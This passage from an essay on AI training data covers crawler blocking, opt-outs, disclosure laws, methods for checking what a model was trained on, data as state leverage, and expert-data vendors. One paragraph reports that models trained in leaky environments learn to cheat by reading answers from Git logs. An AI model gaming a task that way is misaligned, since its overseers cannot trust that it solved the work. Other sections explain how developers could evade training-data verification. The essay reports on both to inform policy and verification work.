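Nonrivalry makes a less lopsided system possible, because a publisher can license its work cheaply to a university and still license the same work to Google for much more. A collecting society, which licenses many owners' works at once, could charge each developer a share of its revenue. At 1%, a company with $10 million in revenue would pay $100,000 and one with $10 billion would pay $100 million, for the same library. This would get more owners paid and keep small developers in business, but it would do even less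 to restrain AI, since everyone would have access.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

A website owner can try to keep AI developers out without going to court, usually with a robots.txt file. To keep text out of ChatGPT's training, the owner can name GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, in the file and mark the whole site as off-limits to it. This instruction applies only to GPTBot, so if the same file allows Common Crawl's robot, the text still goes into Common Crawl's public archive.

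Many owners have added such instructions. In *How many news websites block AI crawlers?* (2024), Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that 48% of leading news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. The share ranged from 20% in Mexico and Poland to 79% in the United States. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt rules closed off more than 5% of all C4's tokens, and more than 28% of those from its best-maintained and most important sources. Terms of service, which crawlers can't easily read, restricted 45% of C4's tokens.

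But C4 comes from a 2019 crawl, so anyone who had downloaded C4 still had the text that sites closed off in 2024.

Robots.txt is also only a request, and a crawler that ignores it still gets the page. TollBit, a company that helps sites charge AI crawlers, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and its figures include bots that fetch pages to answer users' questions as well as those that collect training data. For *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), researchers at Duke University changed the rules on university websites and tracked how more than 130 bots responded. Bots obeyed stricter rules less often, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

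Network-level blocking is harder to ignore. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can recognize many crawlers by their behavior and refuse to send them the page. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on newly registered sites, and said more than a million customers had already chosen to block them. Some operators disguise their crawlers as ordinary visitors. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of this in August 2025, after setting up new websites that barred all bots and finding that Perplexity's search engine could still describe their contents. Perplexity disputed the account.

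The difference between a request and a barrier can also matter in court. American law prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and publishers have tried to use this prohibition against crawlers. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers included such a claim when they sued Anthropic in October 2026. A site with a paywall or an active block has a better case than one with only a robots.txt file, which states rules for crawlers but doesn't enforce them.

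Cloudflare also offers to charge crawlers. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with the code for "payment required" and a price. If the crawler accepts, Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the crawler's owner and passes the money to the site. At Epoch AI's average of 7,000 bytes, a page holds about 1,750 tokens, so 10 trillion tokens would take 5.7 billion pages. If each page cost one cent, the total would be $57 million, which a leading company could easily afford but a university group probably couldn't.

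Blocking also gives search companies an advantage. Google lets sites opt out of Gemini training separately, but few sites block its main crawler, because doing so removes them from its search results. Google can therefore still read pages that a new competitor can't, and use them in its search engine's AI features.

As a safety measure, crawler blocking works best on developers that identify their crawlers and follow the rules, who are probably also the most willing to filter out hazardous material. Developers that ignore robots.txt get more data than those that comply. Still, a laboratory that has to keep a sensitive dataset online can use these tools to stop crawlers from accidentally copying it into dozens of training sets, ideally while also requiring a login.

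### What a model loses

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how respecting opt-outs affects model performance. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text with and without the sites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025. Both kinds of model did about equally well on tests of general knowledge. Common facts also appear on plenty of sites that hadn't blocked the crawlers. However, when the researchers excluded major biomedical publishers, the models did worse on biomedical questions.

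That second finding matters more for safety, because it suggests that a few owners acting together can reduce a model's ability in one specialized subject. But the owners would have to be willing to withhold their texts. Wiley already sells its texts to AI companies, and a safety rule that relied on publishers' refusal would fail once those companies offered enough money.

Developers can respect opt-outs at a larger scale. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich did so for Apertus, a family of open models released in 2025, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They applied opt-outs from January 2025 to text that crawlers had collected in earlier years, and still had about 15 trillion tokens to train on. Developers who hold old copies can therefore respect an owner's later opt-out, although having the copies also lets them ignore it.

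A stricter approach is to train only on openly licensed text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of it in *The Common Pile v0.1*, from 30 sources including scientific papers, program code, government documents and books whose copyright has expired. Checking the licences took a lot of work, because people often repost others' writing under a licence they have no right to grant. The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. They did better on some tests of knowledge and coding but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because sources such as patents and parliamentary debates contain little about ordinary life.

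This shows that a developer can build a useful model without copying anyone's work against their will. But the Llama models date from 2023, and newer models of about the same size, trained on many times more text, did considerably better than the Common Pile models. Developers would run short of openly licensed text much sooner than they would of web text. The collection also includes biomedical papers, so developers restricted to openly licensed text would still have much of the biology that worries security experts.

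*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tested GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models on 12,916 books, some of them in Books3, a pirated collection that circulated among AI developers. Each model had to fill in a character's name that was hidden in a passage. The models did better on books from Books3, and the difference was larger for less popular books. A model can learn about a famous novel from reviews, summaries and quotations across the web, but the pirated file may be its only source for an obscure one. The test measures how well a model remembers a particular book, so it provides little evidence about whether pirated books improve a model's reasoning.

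Copyright owners may have more influence in smaller languages. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compared Norwegian models trained with and without copyrighted material. Newspapers and nonfiction books improved the results, while fiction may have made them slightly worse. Norway has a handful of large publishers, and if they all turned down a developer, it would struggle to find equally good Norwegian text elsewhere.

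### Withholding data together

One author who withdraws a book changes almost nothing, but a large group might have some bargaining power. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated users withdrawing their ratings from a film recommendation system, and found that this could noticeably harm the recommendations if enough people joined. In *Data Leverage* (2021), Vincent, Li and colleagues described two related tactics. People can poison data by deliberately supplying misleading material, or they can give their data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer. Nonrivalry helps with the second tactic, because users can give the competitor a copy without first getting the original back.

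Data strikes are less effective against language models, because developers keep the text they have already collected. Suppose the people who wrote 20% of all web text go on strike. If their old text also disappeared, a model like Chinchilla would lose a fifth of its training data, and by Hoffmann's formula its loss would rise by about 0.5%. If they withhold only new writing, and web text grows by 3% a year, the developer misses 0.6% of its text after a year, and the loss rises by about 0.01%, which is too little for anyone to notice.

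The formula treats all text as interchangeable, so it understates the effect a specialized group could have. A strike by the few thousand people who write about an obscure programming language might well matter to the model's users. But such groups have trouble withdrawing text they have already published. When Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest. The site restored the posts and suspended some of the accounts. The users had published their answers under an open license, and many archives held copies.

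Strikers are more likely to succeed by withholding data that doesn't exist yet, including live feeds and commissioned work. Virologists, for example, could agree not to measure which mutations make certain viruses spread more easily, or not to publish the results. No developer would have an old copy, and the strikers would need no lawsuit, licence or crawler block. Geneticists did something similar in 1974, when leading researchers called for a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments and laboratories widely observed it until the Asilomar meeting the following year. That pause was short and the field was small, and a longer one would depend on every capable laboratory observing it.

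## Checking what a model was trained on

Outsiders might never find out if a laboratory broke a pause on virus measurements, or if a developer trained on data it had promised to leave out. Copying a dataset leaves the original in place, so the owner's accounts don't show a loss as they would if uranium went missing. Anyone looking for a breach has to check the developer's records or the model itself, and lawmakers have started with the records.

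### The European summary

Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the European Union must publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for the summary. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but developers don't have to report documents that a system only retrieves while answering questions.

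| What an outsider may want to know | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Did it use a well-known public dataset? | The name, if the dataset counts as large |
| Did it copy a particular website? | The domain, if it is in the top 10% by amount of content scraped (small firms may list fewer) |
| Did it use a particular book or photograph? | Nothing about individual works |
| Did it get a private dataset from a third party? | The name if the dataset is publicly known, otherwise a general description; little about commercial licenses |
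| Did it train on another company's model? | The model's name, if that model is on the market |
| How much of each source did it use? | Only the total amount of text, images and so on, in broad ranges |

A newspaper that finds its domain on the list knows that the developer used its site, but it learns very little if the domain is missing. The Commission recommends that developers say on request whether they used a particular site, but this is voluntary. Maynard adds in *EU AI Act training transparency* that a developer that trained almost entirely on licensed data ticks the same box as one that used a single licensed dataset.

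The form is even less useful for checking a safety rule. It includes a question about how the developer removed illegal content, but a table of viral mutations is generally legal to possess, so the developer needn't say whether it filtered one out. If it got the table privately, a general description may be enough. The question about other companies' models could reveal more, because a Chinese developer that distilled Claude and offers the resulting model in Europe would have to name Claude or file a false summary.

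At first, few developers complied. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries and found only four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Apertus, the Swiss model family, got the best grades. Phi-4 got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. In the field for public data, Microsoft had written that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The grades reflect how clearly and fully a developer filled in the form, so a well-written false summary could have got an A.

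The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by some of the same researchers, lists 46 models for which they could find no summary.

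The AI Office can also demand internal documents and run its own evaluations. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the labs. But the Commission says the Office won't check whether a developer used a particular work. Copyright owners still have to prove such use in court, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

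### California's summary

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026, and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its unfair-competition law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

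OpenAI's summary names broad groups such as public material, data from partners and users, and synthetic data. Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the summary doesn't tell copyright owners whether their works are included. Anthropic's first filing was similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

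xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued to block the law. It argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. This is plausible, since a competitor that learned of a good public source could copy it too. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI hadn't identified one, and noted xAI's own statement that many companies' datasets overlap. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, so developers must still comply.

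Copyright lawsuits also discourage disclosure, as Orr observes. A developer that published a list of pirated books would give the authors' lawyers evidence. A regulator concerned with pathogens could avoid this problem by keeping reports confidential. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that developers and data vendors above a certain threshold disclose their pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to a third-party evaluator. If developers and vendors both reported their sales, the evaluator could compare the reports, much as tax authorities compare buyers' and sellers' invoices. If a vendor reported a sale that the developer left out, the evaluator would have good reason to investigate. But this check would not cover data that the developer had scraped, stolen or generated, because no vendor would have reported selling it.

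### The list that nobody could compile

A second California bill, AB 412, would have gone further. Its May 2026 version would have required developers to keep a list of the copyrighted works they trained on, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (EFF, 2026). EFF called this impossible because the US Copyright Office offers no way to search its records in bulk, and magazines or photographs may be registered in groups with little detail about each item. One photo on Flickr may be registered while the next is not, and an owner may register a work after the developer has finished searching.

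In June, legislators reversed the procedure. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), an owner would send the developer the registration numbers of specific works. The developer would then have 30 days to search its training data and report any matches. If the developer didn't answer, the owner would have to give it another 30 days to comply before suing for $1,000 for each day of delay.

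This answers most of EFF's objection, because the developer no longer has to search the whole register. Industry groups still called the bill unworkable and feared large penalties for imperfect lists. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) that, without the bill, an owner must file a lawsuit to find out whether a model was trained on a particular work. A committee held the bill back on August 13, and it went no further.

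The bill suggested searching with content fingerprints. A program could convert every run of, say, eight consecutive words in a book into a number. If a training file produces many of the same numbers, it probably includes part of the book, even if someone has shortened or reformatted the text. The owner can send the numbers without sending the book. A government could check for hazardous documents in the same way, without giving developers another copy. But rewriting a text changes most of its eight-word runs, and the search works only if the developer includes all its files.

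### Testing whether a model recognizes a text

Outsiders who don't trust a developer's records can test the model. In a membership inference test, they check whether the model predicts a text unusually well. They run the text through the model and record the probability it gives to each word that actually comes next. Any model will predict a nursery rhyme well, so they compare the average probability with an estimate of what a model that hadn't trained on the text would give, perhaps using another model to make the estimate.

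Researchers often score such a test by how frequently it ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it. Guessing is right half the time. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and most did barely better than guessing. A large model is usually trained on each document only once or a few times among trillions of tokens, so one document has little effect on it. Texts also overlap, because a news story outside the training data may quote the same press release as one in it.

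Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger method in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, and compared their confidence on that text with that of the model being tested. But the method's accuracy stayed below 70% in realistic conditions, for models with up to a billion parameters. It would also be impractical for a regulator to train dozens of copies of a leading model to test one document.

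Suppose a test flags 3% of the texts a model was trained on and 1% of other texts. A publisher tests 10,000 articles, 1,000 of which were used in training. The test flags about 30 of those and about 90 of the other 9,000, so three quarters of the flagged articles were not used in training.

The same weak signal can be useful across a whole collection. If the developer had used all 10,000 articles, the test would flag about 300 instead of 100, far too large a difference to be luck. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *LLM Dataset Inference*. To see how the test behaves on unseen text, the publisher needs comparable articles that the developer can't have used, such as unpublished drafts. These are hard to find. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that several apparent successes came from comparing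 older texts with newer ones. A program that never consulted the model could tell the two groups apart better than the published tests.

### Planting a string

A data owner can avoid the problem of finding comparable texts by planning ahead. The owner writes 1,000 versions of a meaningless string, such as a catalog code with different random letters in each version, then puts one, chosen at random, in the dataset and keeps the other 999 secret. After a developer releases a model, the owner measures the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 strings.

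If the model never trained on the dataset, its ranking of the strings can't depend on which one the owner chose, so the chosen string is equally likely to end up in any position from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it comes first is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it comes in the top ten is 1 in 100. If the owner planted two strings, each drawn separately from its own 1,000, the chance that both come first is 1 in a million. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend tests of this kind in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), because the random draw lets the owner calculate exactly how often a model that never trained on the data would be wrongly flagged.

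If 1,000 owners each tested a model that had trained on none of their data, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of them would get a 1-in-1,000 result and falsely accuse the developer. Such a result therefore doesn't mean that the developer has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being innocent. Owners who expect to run many tests should plant several strings. They should also deposit a sealed record of which strings they drew beforehand, so that nobody can accuse them of choosing the strings after seeing the results.

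Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that producers of particularly dangerous data plant strings known as canaries in it, both to detect unauthorized training and to prevent it. To prevent it, a careful developer need only search for a published canary and drop any document containing it. BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions, carries a canary, yet OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data.

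Detection is harder because the model has to memorize the string. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted made-up sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their test could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. It distinguished longer sentences repeated 1,000 times from unused ones about 75% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A developer that removes duplicates would delete most of those copies. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models may not provide. A developer that finds the canary can also cut it out and keep the rest of the document.

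### Re-running part of the training

These methods assume that the developer isn't helping. A developer that wants to be believed can offer much stronger evidence. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud call this a proof of training data, and it works roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and regular checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights.
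2. It gives the verifier a hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code, so the developer can't alter the record later.
3. The verifier picks some stretches of training, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and trains on the listed data. The result should match the next checkpoint.
4. The verifier also tests checkpoints on the data that supposedly came just before them. A model is briefly better at text it has just seen, so if that improvement is missing, the developer probably didn't use the data it listed.

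The developer also has to commit in advance to the source of its random numbers. Otherwise, it could choose a convenient order for the data, or starting weights that already contained something learned elsewhere.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats ten. This takes about 1% of the original computing, which would cost $1 million for a $100 million run. If the developer used undeclared data in 300 stretches, the verifier has a 97% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.7^10). If it used such data in only one, the chance is 1%. Storage adds to the cost. A checkpoint that allows training to resume takes about 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, so 1,000 of them take 840 terabytes, or 35 times as much as the text used to pretrain Olmo 3.

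The method requires giving the verifier access to the data and weights, which developers guard closely. The verifier could work inside the developer's own data center to avoid creating another copy. Reinforcement learning would make the training record larger, because the model generates much of its own training data during training and the developer would have to save all of it.

Repeating a training run exactly is also difficult, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and the differences add up over many steps. A verifier that tolerates these differences may also miss a small amount of cheating. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh solved this for small models by recording how the original chip rounded borderline numbers. They reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, but their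 largest language model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

Cryptography may eventually let a developer prove how it trained a model without showing anyone the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) does this for an image model with 10 million parameters. Anyone can check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

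### Showing that nothing else was used

Proving that a developer used the data it listed is much easier than proving that it used nothing else. Suppose a developer lists Wikipedia and a collection of bacterial genomes. A verifier can confirm the model trained on both, but a safety rule may depend on whether it also trained on a table of viral mutations. Finding a canary from that table would prove that it did, but failing to find one would prove little, since the model may have trained on the table without memorizing the canary.

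If repeating the training between two checkpoints with the listed data reproduces the later checkpoint exactly, the developer used no other data in that stretch. To be certain about the whole run, the verifier would have to repeat every stretch, which would take as much computation as the original run. It would also have to confirm that customers are using the final checkpoint and not a version that the developer fine-tuned afterward.

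Another approach is to account for the computing. Chips are rival, so a chip can't spend the same hour on both secret training and the declared run. If a data center's chips could have done 10^25 operations and the declared training used all of them, none were left for a second large run. But a 1% error in the accounts leaves 10^23 operations unexplained, which is more than Google DeepMind needed to train AlphaFold 2 and about 5,000 times what Maiwald and colleagues needed to restore viral knowledge to their largest filtered protein model. Computing accounts can therefore rule out a large undeclared training run, but not training on a small hazardous dataset.

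Employees may notice an undeclared dataset that the accounts miss, because somebody has to obtain it, prepare it and start the training. The more people this takes, the harder it is to keep secret. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

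### Signed records of where data came from

A complete and truthful list of training data can still fail to show where the data came from. A developer could have a model turn a restricted virology table into thousands of questions and answers, then list them as model-generated biology exercises. Provenance records are meant to preserve the history of such data. The best-known standard for them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

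When a newspaper publishes a photograph under this standard, its software computes a hash of the file, adds details such as who took the picture and how it was edited, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the newspaper's public key to check that the newspaper signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. The signature doesn't prove that the details are true. It's also easy to remove, so a file without one isn't necessarily suspicious.

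Even ordinary records of training data are often poor. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues checked more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites had left out the license for over 70% of them, and error rates for licenses exceeded 50%. If a site signed those records, anyone could verify that they came from that site, but not that the licenses were correct.

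A paraphrase has a different hash from the original, so the old signature no longer applies. The C2PA standard lets someone sign a new record that lists earlier files as ingredients. A developer can use it to record that a particular model rewrote a particular article, but a dishonest developer can leave the article out. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that provenance needs attention again each time a system transforms or generates information. For synthetic data, that means recording which model wrote the text and, ideally, what that model had trained on. In the experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, a student model improved at science after training on a teacher model's answers to everyday requests, so a record of the answers alone wouldn't have shown where the improvement came from.

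Some synthetic text leaves a trace in models trained on it, because the provider has marked the text with a pattern of favored words. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected this trace in a model when only 5% of its training text was marked. A model trained without marked text would give such a result less than once in 100,000 tests. Thoroughly paraphrasing the text would weaken the trace, though.

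### Why data claims may depend on chips

Signed records and training logs cover only what a developer chooses to record. A developer could keep perfect records of one training run and carry out another on chips that nobody is monitoring. To rule this out, a verifier needs to know which chips exist and what they have been used for. Hausenloy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the technology to monitor this reliably didn't exist yet.

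Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check what a model was trained on in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally log a hash of the model weights it holds in memory. Inspectors would later read the logs of a random sample of chips. The developer would have to show which training run produced those weights and provide a record of the run, which inspectors could check by repeating parts of the training. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and uses 500 for secret training. If the logs work, inspectors who check 60 random chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 500 (1 − 0.95^60).

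Chips could also sign a statement linking the hash of a dataset to the weights trained on it, which would give a provenance record some backing beyond the developer's word. Nvidia's H100 can already prove its identity and the state of its firmware to a remote user, which is a simpler task. Governments would still need to track where the chips go, as chip controls try to do, because inspectors would not see statements signed by unregistered chips.

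These checks work much better for large training runs than for small ones. Wei and colleagues needed less than an hour on a single H100 to partly undo the filtering of Evo 2's training data. If one chip among 10,000 did that work, inspectors who checked 60 would have a 0.6% chance of picking it, and the developer could avoid that risk by renting a chip elsewhere for about $3. For additions that small, a regulator would probably learn more by testing what the finished model can do.

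## Controls on data that must keep being produced

A regulator may be able to influence what a developer trains on next year, even if it can't tell what the developer trained on last year, because some of next year's data doesn't exist yet. A finished archive of news articles is a stock, meaning data that already exists and is useful once copied. Live traffic reports are a flow, because their value depends on continuing supply. A stock's owner loses leverage over a buyer after handing over a copy, but a flow's supplier can still refuse to provide the next batch. Nonrivalry doesn't help the buyer get that batch, because data can't be copied before it is produced.

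### When refusing the next batch hurts

How much a refusal hurts depends first on how quickly old data loses its value. Suppose the value halves every h years. After t years without a delivery, the buyer's old data is worth this share of a fresh supply:

share left = 0.5^(t/h)

A buyer whose data loses half its value every six months has only 25% of that value left after a year without new data, and so has good reason to accept the supplier's terms. With a half-life of ten years, the buyer would still have 93% after a year and could refuse those terms with little loss.

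Old data may also let the buyer predict the new data. A company with five years of electricity readings can estimate next January's demand fairly well, so it may not need the January readings. But a buyer can't work out from old recordings which radio frequencies an enemy's drones will use next month.

The other two conditions concern the suppliers. If ten companies sell roughly the same data, a buyer refused by one can go to the other nine. And if thousands of people each hold a little of the data, someone must be able to cut off access to all of it, such as a ministry that runs the only system through which outsiders can get the data.

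### Data as a bargaining chip for states

The 2026 essay *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, by the blogger guywj, applies this reasoning to middle powers, countries that can't afford to build leading AI models and fear that the United States will restrict access to its own. Many policy papers advise these countries to trade their data for access. guywj thinks this can work, but only for data that is continually renewed and controlled by one institution, and considers such data much rarer than the papers assume.

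The supplier's power also depends on the stage at which the developer uses the data. It is weakest in pretraining, because the weights keep what the model learned. It is stronger in fine-tuning, because the developer comes back from time to time for fresh examples. It is strongest in retrieval, because the system has to consult the live database at every query.

guywj's best example is Ukraine, which lets American AI companies train on millions of drone combat videos but doesn't let them take the files away. This case meets all four conditions reasonably well. Footage from 2023 is much less useful against the electronic warfare of 2025, and the enemy changes its methods on purpose, which makes them hard to predict. Russia films the same war, but American companies can hardly buy from Russia. A center within Ukraine's defense ministry controls access and can change the terms.

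Keeping the files in Ukraine probably matters less than it seems, because a company that leaves still has the weights it trained there. The company comes back for next season's footage, which gives Ukraine leverage, but the supply of new footage will end with the war, so Ukraine can't count on that leverage for long.

An older case is Indonesia's decision in 2007 to stop sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the World Health Organization's laboratories. Indonesia, then the country with the most deaths from the virus, objected that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The virus kept changing unpredictably, so the laboratories needed new samples, which Indonesia's health ministry controlled. In 2011 the organization's members agreed that manufacturers receiving such samples would have to offer something in return, such as donated vaccine. Indonesia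 got a concession, but only after four years in which other countries had less warning of how the virus was changing. The manufacturers' contracts also cover physical samples, so a company that works from a published genetic sequence may owe nothing.

### Experts and practice tasks for hire

AI developers buy their largest commercial flow of data from vendors that hire experts. By June 2026, Mercor's annualized revenue had reached $2 billion, according to 茄子, and the company expected it to reach $2.8 billion by December. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, earns nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Other large vendors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Turing.

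Much of this work now goes into environments, the simulated workplaces that developers use for reinforcement learning. Mercor's specialists, for example, wrote 1,928 tasks and used them to train an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba. EconoTimes reports that the model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. Mercor sells this kind of work, so it had a strong incentive to publish a flattering result, but the gain is large for so few tasks.

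Once Mercor has delivered those 1,928 tasks, no one has to produce them again. Vendors can adapt an environment for the next customer, and some offer standard datasets to several buyers. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, but reselling a finished task costs almost nothing. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk argues that resold datasets are these companies' most profitable product, and that only a rule will stop the companies from selling to Chinese labs.

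Developers keep buying new tasks because a model learns less from old ones as it improves. Reinforcement learning often compares a model's attempts at the same task, so if every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts, all succeed 0.4% of the time when the model's success rate is 50% (0.5^8), 43% when it is 90%, and 92% when it is 99%. A leading developer therefore needs a steady supply of harder tasks, though its own models can write some of them.

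But a task loses its training value separately for each model, so a developer that is a year behind can still use tasks that the leader's models have already mastered. Cutting off new tasks would therefore hurt the leading labs most, as long as their followers could get the old ones. That would help a government that wants to slow the most capable models, but it would be a problem for a US government that wants to hold back Chinese labs.

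American vendors also have competitors abroad. Palazzolo of The Information reports that Appen, an Australian company, increasingly serves Chinese developers. Australian companies can usually sell what US law forbids American ones to sell. China has its own vendors too. 硅星人 reports that UniPat, a company less than a year old, was in talks in September to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba and Tencent among the likely investors.

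Chinese environments may be worse for now. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) describes the environments that Chinese vendors supply to Chinese labs as unreliable. It reports that two thirds of the environments in a set that Xiaomi published leaked information through Git logs, which record past changes to a program. A model can look for the answer in such a log instead of solving the task, so it gets better at cheating. According to EconoTimes, the research firm SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge AI played a major role in improving models from Moonshot and Z.ai. If so, an American refusal to supply environments would probably lower the quality of Chinese labs' training somewhat at first, and would also send more customers to companies like UniPat.

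### Whether vendors should report their customers

The founders of Scale AI and Micro1, which compete with Mercor, have criticized it for selling to Chinese clients (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). Mercor's chief executive denies that the company helps those clients copy American models. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants vendors to choose between government contracts and customers that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies (King (2026), *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that existing law allows the government to stop sales to Chinese clients. US export rules cover technical data as well as goods, so the Commerce Department could perhaps extend them to training environments.

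Hausenloy and colleagues propose a milder measure, modeled on rules that require banks to identify their customers. A vendor would collect a buyer's identity, check it against an independent source, keep records of the sale, and tell the government who had asked for certain datasets. Regulators would set the thresholds based on risk. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that developers can currently buy very large datasets in private deals that nobody can trace.

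Customer checks would expose shell companies and show the government how much Chinese labs buy, but they wouldn't stop a sale by themselves. Mercor presumably knows when it is dealing with Alibaba, so the government would still have to decide whether to allow the deal. A threshold based on quantity would also miss some important sales, since 1,928 tasks made a clear difference to a large model and a dataset about pathogens might be even smaller. For hazardous subjects, the check would have to apply to every sale, whatever its size. Even then, a buyer that passes every check can give the data to someone who would have failed.

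Refusing Chinese customers would cost the vendors money, though probably not enough to ruin them. The six largest Chinese labs spend an estimated $500 million a year with US data-labeling firms. That is about a sixth of what Mercor and Handshake together earn in a year at their recent rates, and it is spread over more vendors than those two.

### The breach at Mercor

A vendor that refuses to sell data to a customer can still have it stolen. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services and is downloaded millions of times a day. The code was found and removed within hours, but it had already collected passwords and other credentials. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

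The four-terabyte figure comes from Lapsus$, the extortion gang that claimed the theft. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the thieves also took customers' training data were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). 茄子 reports that Meta still hadn't resumed the work by late July.

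The thieves allegedly offered the data for $1 million on a nonexclusive basis, so they could sell it repeatedly. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* compares this price with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor pays its contractors every day. At that rate, $1 million would cover about 16 hours of these payments. Kannegieter stresses that outsiders don't know how much of the stolen material is expert data and how much is personnel files.

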